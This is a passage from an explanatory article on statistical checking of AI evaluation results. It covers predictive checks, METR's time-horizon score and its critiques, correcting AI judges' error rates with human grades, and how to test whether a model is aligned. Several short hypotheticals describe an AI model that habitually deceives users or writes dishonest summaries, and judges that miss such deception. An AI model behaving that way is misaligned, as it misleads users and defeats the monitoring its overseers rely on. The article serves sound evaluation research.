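The evaluator then tries the variance of the 20 scenario counts, a measure of how much the scenarios differ. The observed counts, four tens and 16 zeros, have a variance of 16.8. Under a shared rate of 20%, the variance should be about 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and replicated values rarely exceed 3. The observed value is the largest that 40 failures could produce, and the p-value is practically zero. Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, part of the manual for a widely used statistical program, gives a similar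 example in which a statistical model for counts reproduces their mean, with a p-value of 0.49, but none of its replications has a standard deviation as large as the real data's.

One fix is to give each scenario its own failure rate, but the prior for those rates must be chosen carefully. If each rate has a separate flat prior, the posterior pulls the rate down to about 92% for scenarios that always failed and up to about 8% for those that never did, so the replications have too many failures and too little variance. A better choice is a hierarchical model, which treats the 20 rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates its shape as well. These data suggest a distribution with nearly all its weight close to 0 and 1, such as the beta distribution with parameters 0.02 and 0.08 used in the last row of the table.

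| Statistical model | Average replicated total | Average replicated variance |
|---|---|---|
| One shared rate | 41 | 1.6 |
| Separate rates, each with a flat prior | 50 | 13.0 |
| Separate rates from a common distribution | 40 | 16.6 |
| *Observed data* | *40* | *16.8* |

With the common distribution, about 63% of replications match the observed variance, so the check no longer finds a fault.

The repair leaves the estimated rate at 20% but more than triples its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. If all scenarios share one rate, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. If their rates differ, the evaluator has to calculate it from the 20 scenario rates, which have a standard deviation of 0.41. Dividing that by √20 gives 9.2 percentage points. A rough 95% interval widens from 14–26% to 2–38%.

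Statisticians call this pattern clustering. The last nine runs of each scenario only repeat the first, so the 200 runs hold about as much information as 19 independent ones. Running each scenario 100 times would reduce the shared-rate standard error to 0.9 points, but the correct standard error would stay at 9.2 points unless more scenarios were added.

### What a repeat of the study keeps fixed

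The figure of 9.2 points applies to a repeat of the evaluation with new scenarios. If the repeat used the same 20, the AI model would presumably fail in the same four, and the total would again be close to 40. With new scenarios of the same general kind, the total would usually be between 20 and 60. Every predictive check involves an imagined repeat like this, called a replication, and the analyst has to decide what stays the same in it.

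In Box's check on p(y), each replication also draws new parameters from the prior. Statisticians now call this a prior predictive check. In the earlier example of ten runs, where the prior was centred on 0.2, eight failures gave a value of 0.0013. The posterior predictive p-value for the same result is 0.026. It is less extreme because the eight failures have already shifted the posterior towards higher failure rates, so replications drawn from it contain more failures.

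Gelman and colleagues used an artificial example to show why they preferred the posterior version. An analyst has 100 measurements with an average of 5.1 and a largest absolute value of 8.1, and assumes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst knows nothing about the mean, so the prior for it is uniform between −100,000 and 100,000. In the posterior predictive check, 8.1 is slightly high but unremarkable, with a p-value of 15%. In the prior predictive check, the largest absolute value is typically in the tens of thousands, so 8.1 is far too small. The results differ because the posterior check uses the prior only as a starting point to be updated by the data, while Box's prior predictive check also tests whether the prior itself is a plausible description of the world.

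Simulating from the prior before any data arrive is still useful because it shows what the prior implies. Stan simulates football matches from a prior that a standard textbook recommends as uninformative. In 19 of 20 simulated matches, one team wins by more than 100 goals, and in four the margin is over 10,000. A flat prior on the misbehaviour rate has a milder form of the same defect: it implies that the AI model will misbehave in half of its runs on average.

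### Using the data twice

The check on the total number of failures passed easily, but it would have passed with almost any total, because fitting the shared rate to the observed total gives replications with about the same total. If the evaluator who saw eight failures in ten runs had used a flat prior, the posterior predictive p-value for the count would have been 0.55.

When a posterior predictive check uses the sample mean to test a normal model with a flat prior on the true mean, the p-value is always 0.5. Suppose the sample mean is y and its standard error is 1. The posterior for the true mean is then a normal distribution centred on y. A replicated sample mean adds its own sampling error, so it has a normal distribution centred on y with variance 2. Half of that distribution lies above y, whatever y is. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005)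 derives a formula that covers other normal priors. When the discrepancy is the distance between the sample mean and the true mean, the p-value approaches 0.5 as the sample grows or the prior flattens, regardless of the data.

Critics trace this behaviour to using the data twice, once to fit the statistical model and again to test it. *P Values for Composite Null Models* (Bayarri and Berger, 2000) gives an example in which this double use hides a gross error. The statistical model assumes normal data with a mean of zero and an unknown variance, and the discrepancy is the distance of the sample mean from zero. The p-value should approach zero as the data move further from zero. However, the statistical model can fit distant data only with a larger variance, which also makes its replications scatter more widely. With four observations, the p-value never falls below 0.12, however far the data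 are from zero, whereas the p-value from an ordinary t-test has no such lower limit.

Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000) proved in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models* that the p-values stay too close to one half, however large the sample, if the average value of the test statistic depends on the parameters that the analyst estimates. Statisticians call such a test conservative, meaning that it raises false alarms less often than its stated rate. It usually misses more real faults as a result.

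In one example from Robins and colleagues, the analyst fits a straight-line relationship with one variable and then checks whether a second variable also matters. If the two variables are uncorrelated, the check works normally. As their correlation approaches 1, the check's power falls below 5%, even where a properly calibrated test would have a power of 80%. By their formula, a p-value of 0.25 is unremarkable when the correlation is zero but corresponds to a calibrated p-value of less than one in a billion when the correlation is 0.99. Robins and colleagues compared reading an uncalibrated p-value to hearing that the temperature is 30 degrees without knowing whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit.

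An extreme p-value is easier to interpret than a moderate one. Meng proved in 1994 that, averaged over the prior, a posterior predictive p-value of α or less occurs at most 2α of the time when the statistical model is right. A value of 0.001 is therefore strong evidence of a fault in the model. A value of 0.3 may mean that the model fits well, or that the discrepancy measures a feature that fitting the model has already matched to the data. The variance between scenarios was a good choice of discrepancy in the example because no single failure rate could reproduce it.

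### Whether a value of one half is a defect

In *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, Gelman (2013) accepted the mathematics but disputed that it reveals a defect. In the first example, an analyst observes a single value of 500 with a standard error of 1. The prior for the true mean is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100, so the observation is five standard deviations from the prior mean. The posterior predictive p-value is 0.486, while recalibrating it against the prior gives 0.0000003.

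Gelman preferred the posterior predictive p-value of 0.486 to the recalibrated value. The posterior is centred on 499.95, which is a good estimate because a prior this wide has almost no effect on it. Changing the prior's standard deviation to 50 or 5,000 would leave the fit that the analyst intends to use essentially the same, but the recalibrated value would be practically zero at 50 and almost one half at 5,000. A posterior predictive p-value of 0.4 means that, if the statistical model is right, a replication has a 40% chance of exceeding the observed value, and Gelman saw no need for any other calibration. All the statistical models in Gelman's work are false anyway, so the aim is to find where their predictions fail rather than to reject them as often as possible.

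In the second example, Gelman conceded that the check can miss a misfit. An analyst wants to check the skewness of 1,000 measurements, but 990 are missing, so the analyst fills them in by simulating from the statistical model. The completed data set then looks much like a replication even if the ten real values are clearly skewed. An evaluator would have the same problem if people graded only ten of 1,000 transcripts and the measurement model supplied the other 990 grades. Gelman recommended avoiding discrepancies that depend heavily on simulated or unobserved quantities.

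The epidemiologist Sander Greenland was not persuaded by the first example. In an email exchange that Gelman published as *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (Gelman and Greenland, 2014), Greenland argued that a value of 500 signals that something is badly wrong. Someone may have recorded the data in the wrong units, or even invented them. An analyst would want to know this before combining the data with the prior, and the posterior check conceals it. Greenland proposed that analysts always report a prior or recalibrated check next to the posterior one. Gelman thought this was often a good idea but would not make it a rule, because the right replication depends on how the analyst will use the results, and because Box's check is impossible with a completely flat prior.

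Greenland's advice seems better when the prior contains real information. If earlier versions of an AI model misbehaved in about 20% of runs and a new one misbehaves in 80%, the evaluator should look for a broken tool or a faulty judge, even if the sample is large enough that the prior doesn't affect the estimate. When the prior was chosen only for convenience, as in the example of 100 measurements, a conflict with it is no cause for concern.

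### Checks that avoid the double use

One remedy keeps the posterior predictive p-value and corrects its scale. Hjort and colleagues simulate many data sets from the prior and the statistical model, run the whole check on each, and find how often the p-value is as low as the one for the real data. This takes a lot of computation, because every simulated data set needs its own posterior and replications. The result also depends on the prior, which Gelman objected to. Bayarri and Berger instead remove the test statistic's contribution from the posterior before simulating. In their example with four observations, this gives exactly the ordinary t-test, but the calculation can be difficult for complicated statistical models.

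A simpler idea is to fit the statistical model to one part of the data and check it on the rest. According to Bayarri and Berger's *Rejoinder* (2000), the statistician Michael Evans considered this the only way to avoid using the data twice. In the example of 20 scenarios, an evaluator could fit the shared rate to ten randomly chosen scenarios and predict the total for the other ten. If three of the four failing scenarios are in the first group, the evaluator would predict about 30 failures in the second group but observe 10, a gap of three standard deviations. So even a check of the total, which the model could hardly fail before, can now reveal the problem.

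The check does not always detect the clustering. In 42% of random splits, each group gets two of the failing scenarios, and the prediction is almost perfect. The evaluator must also keep all runs of a scenario in the same group. If half the runs of every scenario go into each group, both groups have 20 failures, and the check on the total can never detect the clustering.

Splitting also leaves less data for fitting. Leave-one-out checks lose less by setting aside one observation at a time, fitting the statistical model to all the others, and calculating the probability it predicts for a value no higher than the one set aside. If the statistical model is right, these probabilities should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. (Counts need a small random adjustment, because they can take only a few values.) In the example, the evaluator would set aside a whole scenario. A shared rate fitted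 to the other 19 gives a scenario with ten failures a probability of less than one in ten million, but the true data contain four such scenarios. Setting aside single runs would not reveal this misfit, because 20% of runs fail, as the shared rate predicts.

The probabilities are not independent, since each observation helps to fit the statistical model that predicts every other one. In *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, Tesso and Vehtari (2026) proved that this dependence can be substantial in small samples and that it varies with the complexity of the statistical model. Standard tests of evenness don't account for it and therefore reject too rarely. Their tests calculate a p-value at each point of the distribution and combine these p-values by a method that allows for dependence. In their simulations, these tests detected faults much more often than the standard ones. Tesso and Vehtari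 also colour the parts of the graph where the data depart from the prediction, so the analyst can see what kind of fault to look for.

Uniform parametrization checks, a method from 2025, use all the data for both fitting and testing but give calibrated p-values. The analyst first writes the statistical model as a recipe that turns independent random numbers between 0 and 1 into parameters and then into data. The analyst then draws one set of parameters from the posterior and runs the recipe backwards to recover the random numbers that would have produced those parameters and the observed data. If the statistical model and its prior are right, the recovered numbers are independent and evenly spread at any sample size.

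This works because p(y | θ) p(θ) = p(θ | y) p(y), the identity behind Box's division between estimation and criticism. Drawing the data first and then the parameters from the posterior gives the same joint distribution as drawing the parameters first and then the data.

Since each recovered number belongs to a particular part of the model, the check can also help locate a fault. In Gelman's example, the number for the prior would be about 0.9999997, while the number for the measurement error would look ordinary. The analyst would get the warning Greenland wanted, and evidence that the fault lies in the prior or the scale of the data rather than in the assumed size of the measurement error. The method needs the prior to be a genuine probability distribution, so a completely flat one doesn't work. It also depends on a random draw from the posterior, so two analysts with the same data can get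 different p-values unless they combine the results of several draws.

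## Do the statistical models behind AI evaluation scores fit their data?

The checks described so far need a fully stated measurement model and the results it was fitted to. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, publishes both for a score called the time horizon, so outsiders have refitted the statistical model and looked for faults. The time horizon measures capability, not alignment, but the faults critics found can also occur in a misbehaviour rate.

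### From task lengths to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time. METR gives the model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The version of the test that METR released in January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The tasks take people from about a second to more than 20 hours, and an AI model usually attempts each one six to eight times.

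Let t be the length of a task and h the AI model's 50% horizon. METR assumes that the probability of success follows a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In this formula the odds of success are (h/t)^β, so they are even when t equals h. Success 80% of the time means odds of 4 to 1, which gives

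80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

An AI model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours if the slope is 0.6, and 2.1 hours if it is 0.8.

The fitted curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa pointed out that an AI model can improve on hard tasks and get a lower 80% horizon because the fitted curve becomes shallower. Kwa also explained that METR reports no 99% horizon because it would need about 300 varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The rule of three would suggest the same number of tasks for ruling out a 1% failure rate. If broken tasks capped every AI model's success rate at 98%, the method would put every 99% horizon at zero.

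### Failures on very easy tasks

In March 2026 METR published a critique of its own method, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, by Alexander Barry. One problem Barry identified is that the logistic curve has thin tails, so it predicts almost certain success on tasks much shorter than the horizon. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.8, it predicts one failure in 194 attempts at a one-minute task. Real AI models fail very easy tasks more often than such curves predict. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, and because these failures are so improbable under a steep curve, a few of them are enough to make a shallower one fit better. With the same horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts one failure in 53 attempts.

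The shallower slope also changes the horizon, because the test has few long tasks to constrain the far end of the curve. Suppose medium-length tasks fix the curve at 80% success for two-hour tasks. The curve then reaches 50% at about 11 hours if the slope is 0.8, but at about 20 hours if the slope is 0.6. Failing easy tasks can therefore raise an AI model's 50% horizon. Barry showed this by changing the data for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

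A mistake in METR's fitting procedure had made the slopes even shallower. The procedure included regularization, a penalty that analysts often use to stop a fit from following noise. The penalty grew with β², so it pulled every slope towards zero. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, and the 50% horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20%.

Barry then tried eleven alternatives to METR's curve. One assumed that an AI model has at least a 0.5% chance of failing any task, however easy, which resembles Box's small allowance for bungled runs. Others used curves with thicker tails, or smoothed the success rates without a formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the highest estimate of the 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest estimate of the 80% horizon was about twice the lowest.

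To compare the curves, Barry left out an AI model's results on one family of tasks, fitted each curve to the rest, predicted the missing results, and repeated this for every family. Leaving out single tasks would have made prediction too easy, because tasks in the same family can be very similar. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted best, so estimating a separate slope for each model had added more noise than information. The shared slope puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes, roughly 30% below METR's figure. The prediction results are a good reason to prefer a shared slope in general, but they are weaker evidence for this particular horizon, because most of the tasks in the comparison are much shorter than 8 hours.

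### How much depends on the tasks

Prompts and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public. When Barry left these out, the 50% horizons of most AI models changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Training on the public tasks could produce such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Most of the difference came from four long tasks that involved optimising machine-learning code, on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Barry thought the most likely explanation was that a few tasks can have a large effect on the score.

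The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times from people's successful attempts, or to an expert's estimate if nobody has completed it. Barry found that about 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are probably shorter than recorded, because overestimated tasks are more likely to be among them. This would make the highest 50% horizons too long.

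To estimate the effect, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated the trend back to error-free data. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but this estimate is rough because adding as much error as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
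|---|---|
| Logistic curve, all tasks | 12 hours |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours |
| One slope for all AI models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these figures are within the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate, which is 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR calculates its intervals by drawing families, tasks and attempts at random from the data, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve each time. The width of the interval therefore reflects which tasks happened to be in the test, and Barry considered this a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

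The growth rate of time horizons is much less sensitive than their level to how the human times are estimated. In late November 2026 the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler repeated METR's calculation while allowing for uncertainty in the human times (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time, but one that grows with task length could. This could happen if, for instance, METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test for such an error without more data.

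Whether these faults matter depends on how people use the score, as Box's advice about tigers and mice suggests. Kwa regarded the trend as the main result and thought it made little sense to care whether one AI model was 10 or 20% ahead of another.

### Tasks of equal length that are not equally hard

METR's curve gives every task of the same length the same chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this is far from true of individual tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed on every attempt at another third. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, six attempts at a task would all have the same outcome only 3% of the time.

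This is the same clustering as in the earlier example of 20 scenarios. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found it throughout METR's data. Under the curve with a shared slope, all of an AI model's attempts at a task should have the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they do in 83%. This doesn't by itself make the horizon wrong, because the curve can still give the right average success rate for each task length. METR's confidence intervals also allow for clustering, because METR randomly draws whole tasks and families to calculate them. The misfit does affect how to interpret the score, because a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI model has an even chance at every two-hour task.

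Item response models, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, give each task its own difficulty. In the simplest version, AI model j has an ability a_j, task i has a difficulty b_i, and the probability of success is

p = σ(a_j − b_i).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, and when ability is two units higher, it is 88%. The analyst estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that a task's failure rate is not enough to measure its difficulty, because the rate also depends on the abilities of the AI models that attempted it.

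With a shared slope, METR's formula has the same form, where the logarithm of the horizon is the ability and the logarithm of human time is the difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed the assumption about difficulty. In their hierarchical model, a task's difficulty is a flexible function of human time plus two random terms, one for the task's family and one for the task itself.

They found that difficulty hardly rises as the time people need for a task goes from 2 to 30 minutes. An increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. On tasks left out of the fitting, the hierarchical model was more accurate on average than the shared-slope curve by all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from AI models of GPT-4's era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The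 fitted curves were nearly the same for the most capable AI models, so this correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

### Checking an item response model

Sun and colleagues fitted the simple item response model to 25 benchmarks and reported seven diagnostics for each. Four check the table of results before fitting, such as whether it is informative enough to estimate difficulties. The other three are standard checks that the sampling algorithm has converged on the posterior. All the benchmarks passed, but the algorithm can converge even if the statistical model is badly wrong. Better evidence about fit comes from comparing the model with more flexible ones, which Sun and colleagues also did, and from studying its residuals.

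Residuals can show whether a statistical model has missed something that several AI models or tasks have in common. In the talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec looked at the residuals of METR's curve and found that they were correlated in blocks, both between AI models and between tasks. If the curve captured everything systematic, one AI model's residuals would not help predict another's. Some correlation is inevitable when a curve ignores differences in difficulty, because an unusually hard task lowers the result of every AI model that attempts it.

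Ududec proposed a statistical model in which a long task succeeds only if every step does, so the task's probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of success, the task has a 37% chance. A version with separate effects for AI models and tasks removed the correlations between AI models but not those between tasks. Ududec did not know whether the remaining correlations came from the choice of tasks or from a further fault in the statistical model.

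Differences in difficulty also affect what an 80% horizon means. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguished two definitions. The typical horizon is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty. The marginal horizon is the length at which its average success over all tasks is 80%. Suppose that at its typical horizon, an AI model succeeds 80% of the time on the third of tasks that are of average difficulty, 98% on an easier third and 25% on a harder third. Its average success is 68%, because success on the easier tasks can exceed 80% by at most 20 points, while success on the harder tasks can fall much further below it. Tasks would have to be shorter for the average to reach 80%, so the marginal horizon is shorter than the typical one.

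Moss estimated the difference at roughly a factor of ten or more and concluded that METR, by reporting something like the typical horizon, greatly overstated what AI models can do reliably. METR staff replied in the comments that their curve is fitted to easy and hard tasks together, so it is closer to the marginal definition. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong.

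The figures still disagreed. For one leading AI model, Moss's marginal 80% horizon was about 5 minutes and METR's was 42. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected that Moss's analysis treated errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, which would make tasks look more varied than they are and shorten the marginal horizon. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them, so the data provide little evidence either way.

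### Four curves for the same past

Moss also tested how far the data could support a forecast by fitting four curves to the growth of ability over time. With a straight line, time horizons grow exponentially, doubling about every 4.3 months. A quadratic curve and a power law both allow growth to speed up, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted the existing results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss calculated when each would reach a 50% horizon of 125 years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated programming.

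| Growth of ability | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never reached | |

Each interval assumes that its own curve is correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date, and the posterior for that date hardly differed from the prior. A METR researcher suggested that some of the curves would fit less well if the results went back to 2019, but when Moss added the older AI models, the curves still fitted about equally well. A predictive check cannot distinguish between statistical models that agree wherever there are data, so a forecaster who prefers one of these curves needs a reason from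 outside METR's results.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these tasks, AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

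Longer tasks should help estimate the far end of the curve, which was so uncertain in the earlier version that METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. But using them requires a new assumption, that difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans in the same way beyond the range already tested. Nguyen and Fithian had warned that there is no reason to expect this.

### Construct validity

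A statistical model can fit its data well even if the score measures something other than what its users want to know. Psychologists call the match between a measurement and the thing it is supposed to measure construct validity. For the time horizon, Nguyen and Fithian break this into several questions, including whether the tasks resemble real work, whether a single number can describe an AI model's ability, and whether human time predicts difficulty. Their checks support using human time to predict difficulty on METR's software tasks, but the relationship does not hold everywhere. Kwa notes that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of paid freelance programming tasks, which should roughly reflect the hours of work, and an AI model's success on them.

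Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "improving exponentially" need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius, and that no measure of AI capability has one. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example of this problem. Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons follow the pair's ability estimates almost perfectly, and more closely than they follow the pair's re-estimated horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better guide to AI models' relative ability than to how many hours of human work they can do.

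Statistical models that combine many benchmarks can have a similar problem. Researchers often use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) points out that larger AI models tend to do better on almost everything, so the main "ability" this method finds largely reflects size. In Kearns's alternative, size can influence several abilities, which then influence the scores, with some measurement error. This model fitted the data better after accounting for complexity, and it removed the dominant factor. It also predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws, which predict an AI model's performance on other tasks from a few numbers that summarize its benchmark scores, rather than from its size.

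A benchmark can miss changes in an AI model if its questions leave gaps in the range of difficulty. Sun and colleagues proved that if a model improves only within such a gap, no statistical test can reliably detect the improvement, however many times the evaluator repeats each question. The same would apply to an alignment evaluation that includes only mild and extreme temptations to misbehave, if a new model has changed only in how it responds to moderate ones.

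### The judge as part of the measurement model

METR scores most of its tasks automatically, but a misbehaviour rate usually depends on a judge's reading of transcripts, so the measurement model should account for the judge's mistakes. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a transcript containing misbehaviour, and its specificity, c, is the probability that it does not flag a transcript without misbehaviour.

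If the true misbehaviour rate is θ, the judge correctly flags a share sθ of all transcripts. It also wrongly flags a share (1 − c)(1 − θ). The observed rate, q, is the sum of the two:

q = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98.5%, and flags 2% of transcripts. The corrected rate is (0.02 − 0.015) / 0.885, or about 0.6%. In 10,000 transcripts, about 56 would contain real misbehaviour, and the judge would flag about 51 of them. It would also flag about 149 harmless ones, so about three-quarters of the 200 flags would be false alarms.

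When misbehaviour is rare, the result depends heavily on specificity. The next table keeps the observed rate at 2% and the sensitivity at 90%.

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 97.5% | −0.6% |
| 98% | 0% |
| 98.5% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1.1% |
| 99.5% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 2.2% |

The first row is a simple example of model criticism, because a negative rate is impossible. A judge with a specificity of 97.5% would flag at least 2.5% of transcripts even if the AI model never misbehaved. An observed rate of 2% would mean the assumed specificity was wrong, unless the sample was small enough for chance to explain the gap.

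Evaluators rarely know the specificity precisely enough for this correction. If they estimate 98.5% from 500 harmless transcripts checked by people, the 95% interval runs from about 97.4% to 99.6%, and the corrected rate could be anything from zero to 1.8%. Sensitivity matters less in this example, since lowering it to 80% only raises the corrected rate from 0.56% to 0.64%. But it is harder to measure, because 500 random transcripts would contain only about three cases of real misbehaviour. Checking only the transcripts the judge flagged would reveal its false alarms but none of the cases it missed.

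Judge errors can also make two AI models with the same true rate appear different. Suppose both have a true rate of 0.56%, but the second writes in a style that the judge more often flags by mistake, which lowers the specificity for its transcripts to 97.5%. The judge would flag about 2% of the first model's transcripts and 3% of the second's. With 10,000 transcripts each, the gap is more than four standard errors, so an ordinary significance test would give a false positive, and adding transcripts would only make the result more significant.

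### Correcting the judge with human grades

Researchers often defend using an AI judge by showing that it agrees closely with people on a small sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested this defence in simulations and found that it fails. For many common measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with a small consistent bias and little random error agrees well with people, but the low noise makes the bias look like a significant difference. In one demonstration, a real AI judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant finding that was entirely false.

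Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human grades to measure the judge's bias. Suppose people grade 500 of the 10,000 transcripts and find misbehaviour in three of them, while the judge flagged ten of the same 500. The judge's rate for this sample is 1.4 percentage points too high, and subtracting that from its overall rate of 2% gives 0.6%. The evaluator doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity, but the method assumes the human grades are correct. If people overlook the same deception as the judge, the corrected rate will still be too low.

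In this example the judge adds little to the estimate's precision. The 500 human grades alone also give 0.6%, with a standard error of about 0.35 points, while the simple correction has a standard error of more than 0.5. Refined versions of the method give the judge's scores less weight when they predict the human grades poorly. With the best weight, the standard error would fall to about 0.3 points.

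Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge with 90% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity grades more than 98% of transcripts correctly, but its squared correlation with the true grades is only about 0.22. This is because almost all of its correct grades are for harmless transcripts, and a judge that never flagged anything would also grade those correctly.

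Both corrections produce an average over all transcripts, but the judge may be much less reliable in some scenarios than in others. Suppose the 10,000 transcripts come from 100 scenarios with 100 runs each. If false alarms were equally likely everywhere, each scenario would average about 1.5. If human graders found 20 in one scenario, something about that scenario would almost certainly be causing the errors, and the evaluator could rewrite the judge's instructions or grade those runs by hand.

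A hierarchical model can allow for such differences by giving each scenario its own misbehaviour and false-alarm rates. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, released HiBayES, a toolkit for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation results, even when there are very few data points. Human grades from many scenarios are still needed to separate the two rates, because a scenario with more flags could have them because the AI model misbehaves more there or because the judge makes more mistakes.

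## How can behaviour be tested when "aligned" has no probability distribution?

The checks described so far compare results with the probabilities that a measurement model assigns to them. To test an AI model's behaviour in the same way, an evaluator would need to know how probable each reply would be if the AI model were aligned. Nobody has such a distribution, so evaluators have to replace "aligned" with a claim that data can contradict.

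### The missing distribution

A language model does assign probabilities to text. It writes a reply one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a fraction of public services reveal these probabilities, which they give as logarithms, called log probabilities.

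Full access to an AI model's probabilities would not solve the problem, because they describe only what that model tends to write. If an evaluator used them in Box's check on p(y), the model's replies would nearly always pass, whatever their content, because the model drew them from those probabilities. For example, a model that habitually deceives users gives deceptive replies a high probability, so the check would rarely flag them.

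Calling an AI model aligned doesn't specify how likely it is to give each possible response. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a failed experiment. An aligned model could write any of thousands of honest summaries, or ask what the summary is for, and nobody has specified how often it should do each. Even one dishonest summary in 1,000 requests doesn't contradict the claim that the model is aligned unless someone has decided how many are acceptable.

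An evaluator can make the claim testable by setting a limit on a rate, for instance that a particular judge will flag fewer than one in 1,000 replies to a particular set of requests. If the runs are independent, the number of flags follows the same kind of distribution as the number of failures in ten tasks, and the rule of three applies. Alternatively, the evaluator can claim that the AI model behaves like a chosen reference, for instance that its replies to these requests have the same distribution as those of the version that passed last month's review. Nobody can write down a formula for either distribution, but the evaluator can draw samples from both. Choosing the limit or the reference still requires a judgement about which conduct is acceptable.

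### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test starts from the assumption that two sources have the same distribution and needs only samples from each. Many tests for language models use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which depends on a kernel, a function k that scores how alike two replies are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, define it as

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

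where E means the average, a and a′ are two independent replies from the reference, and b and b′ are two from the AI model being tested. If the sources have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. It is positive if, on average, replies resemble others from their own source more than replies from the other source.
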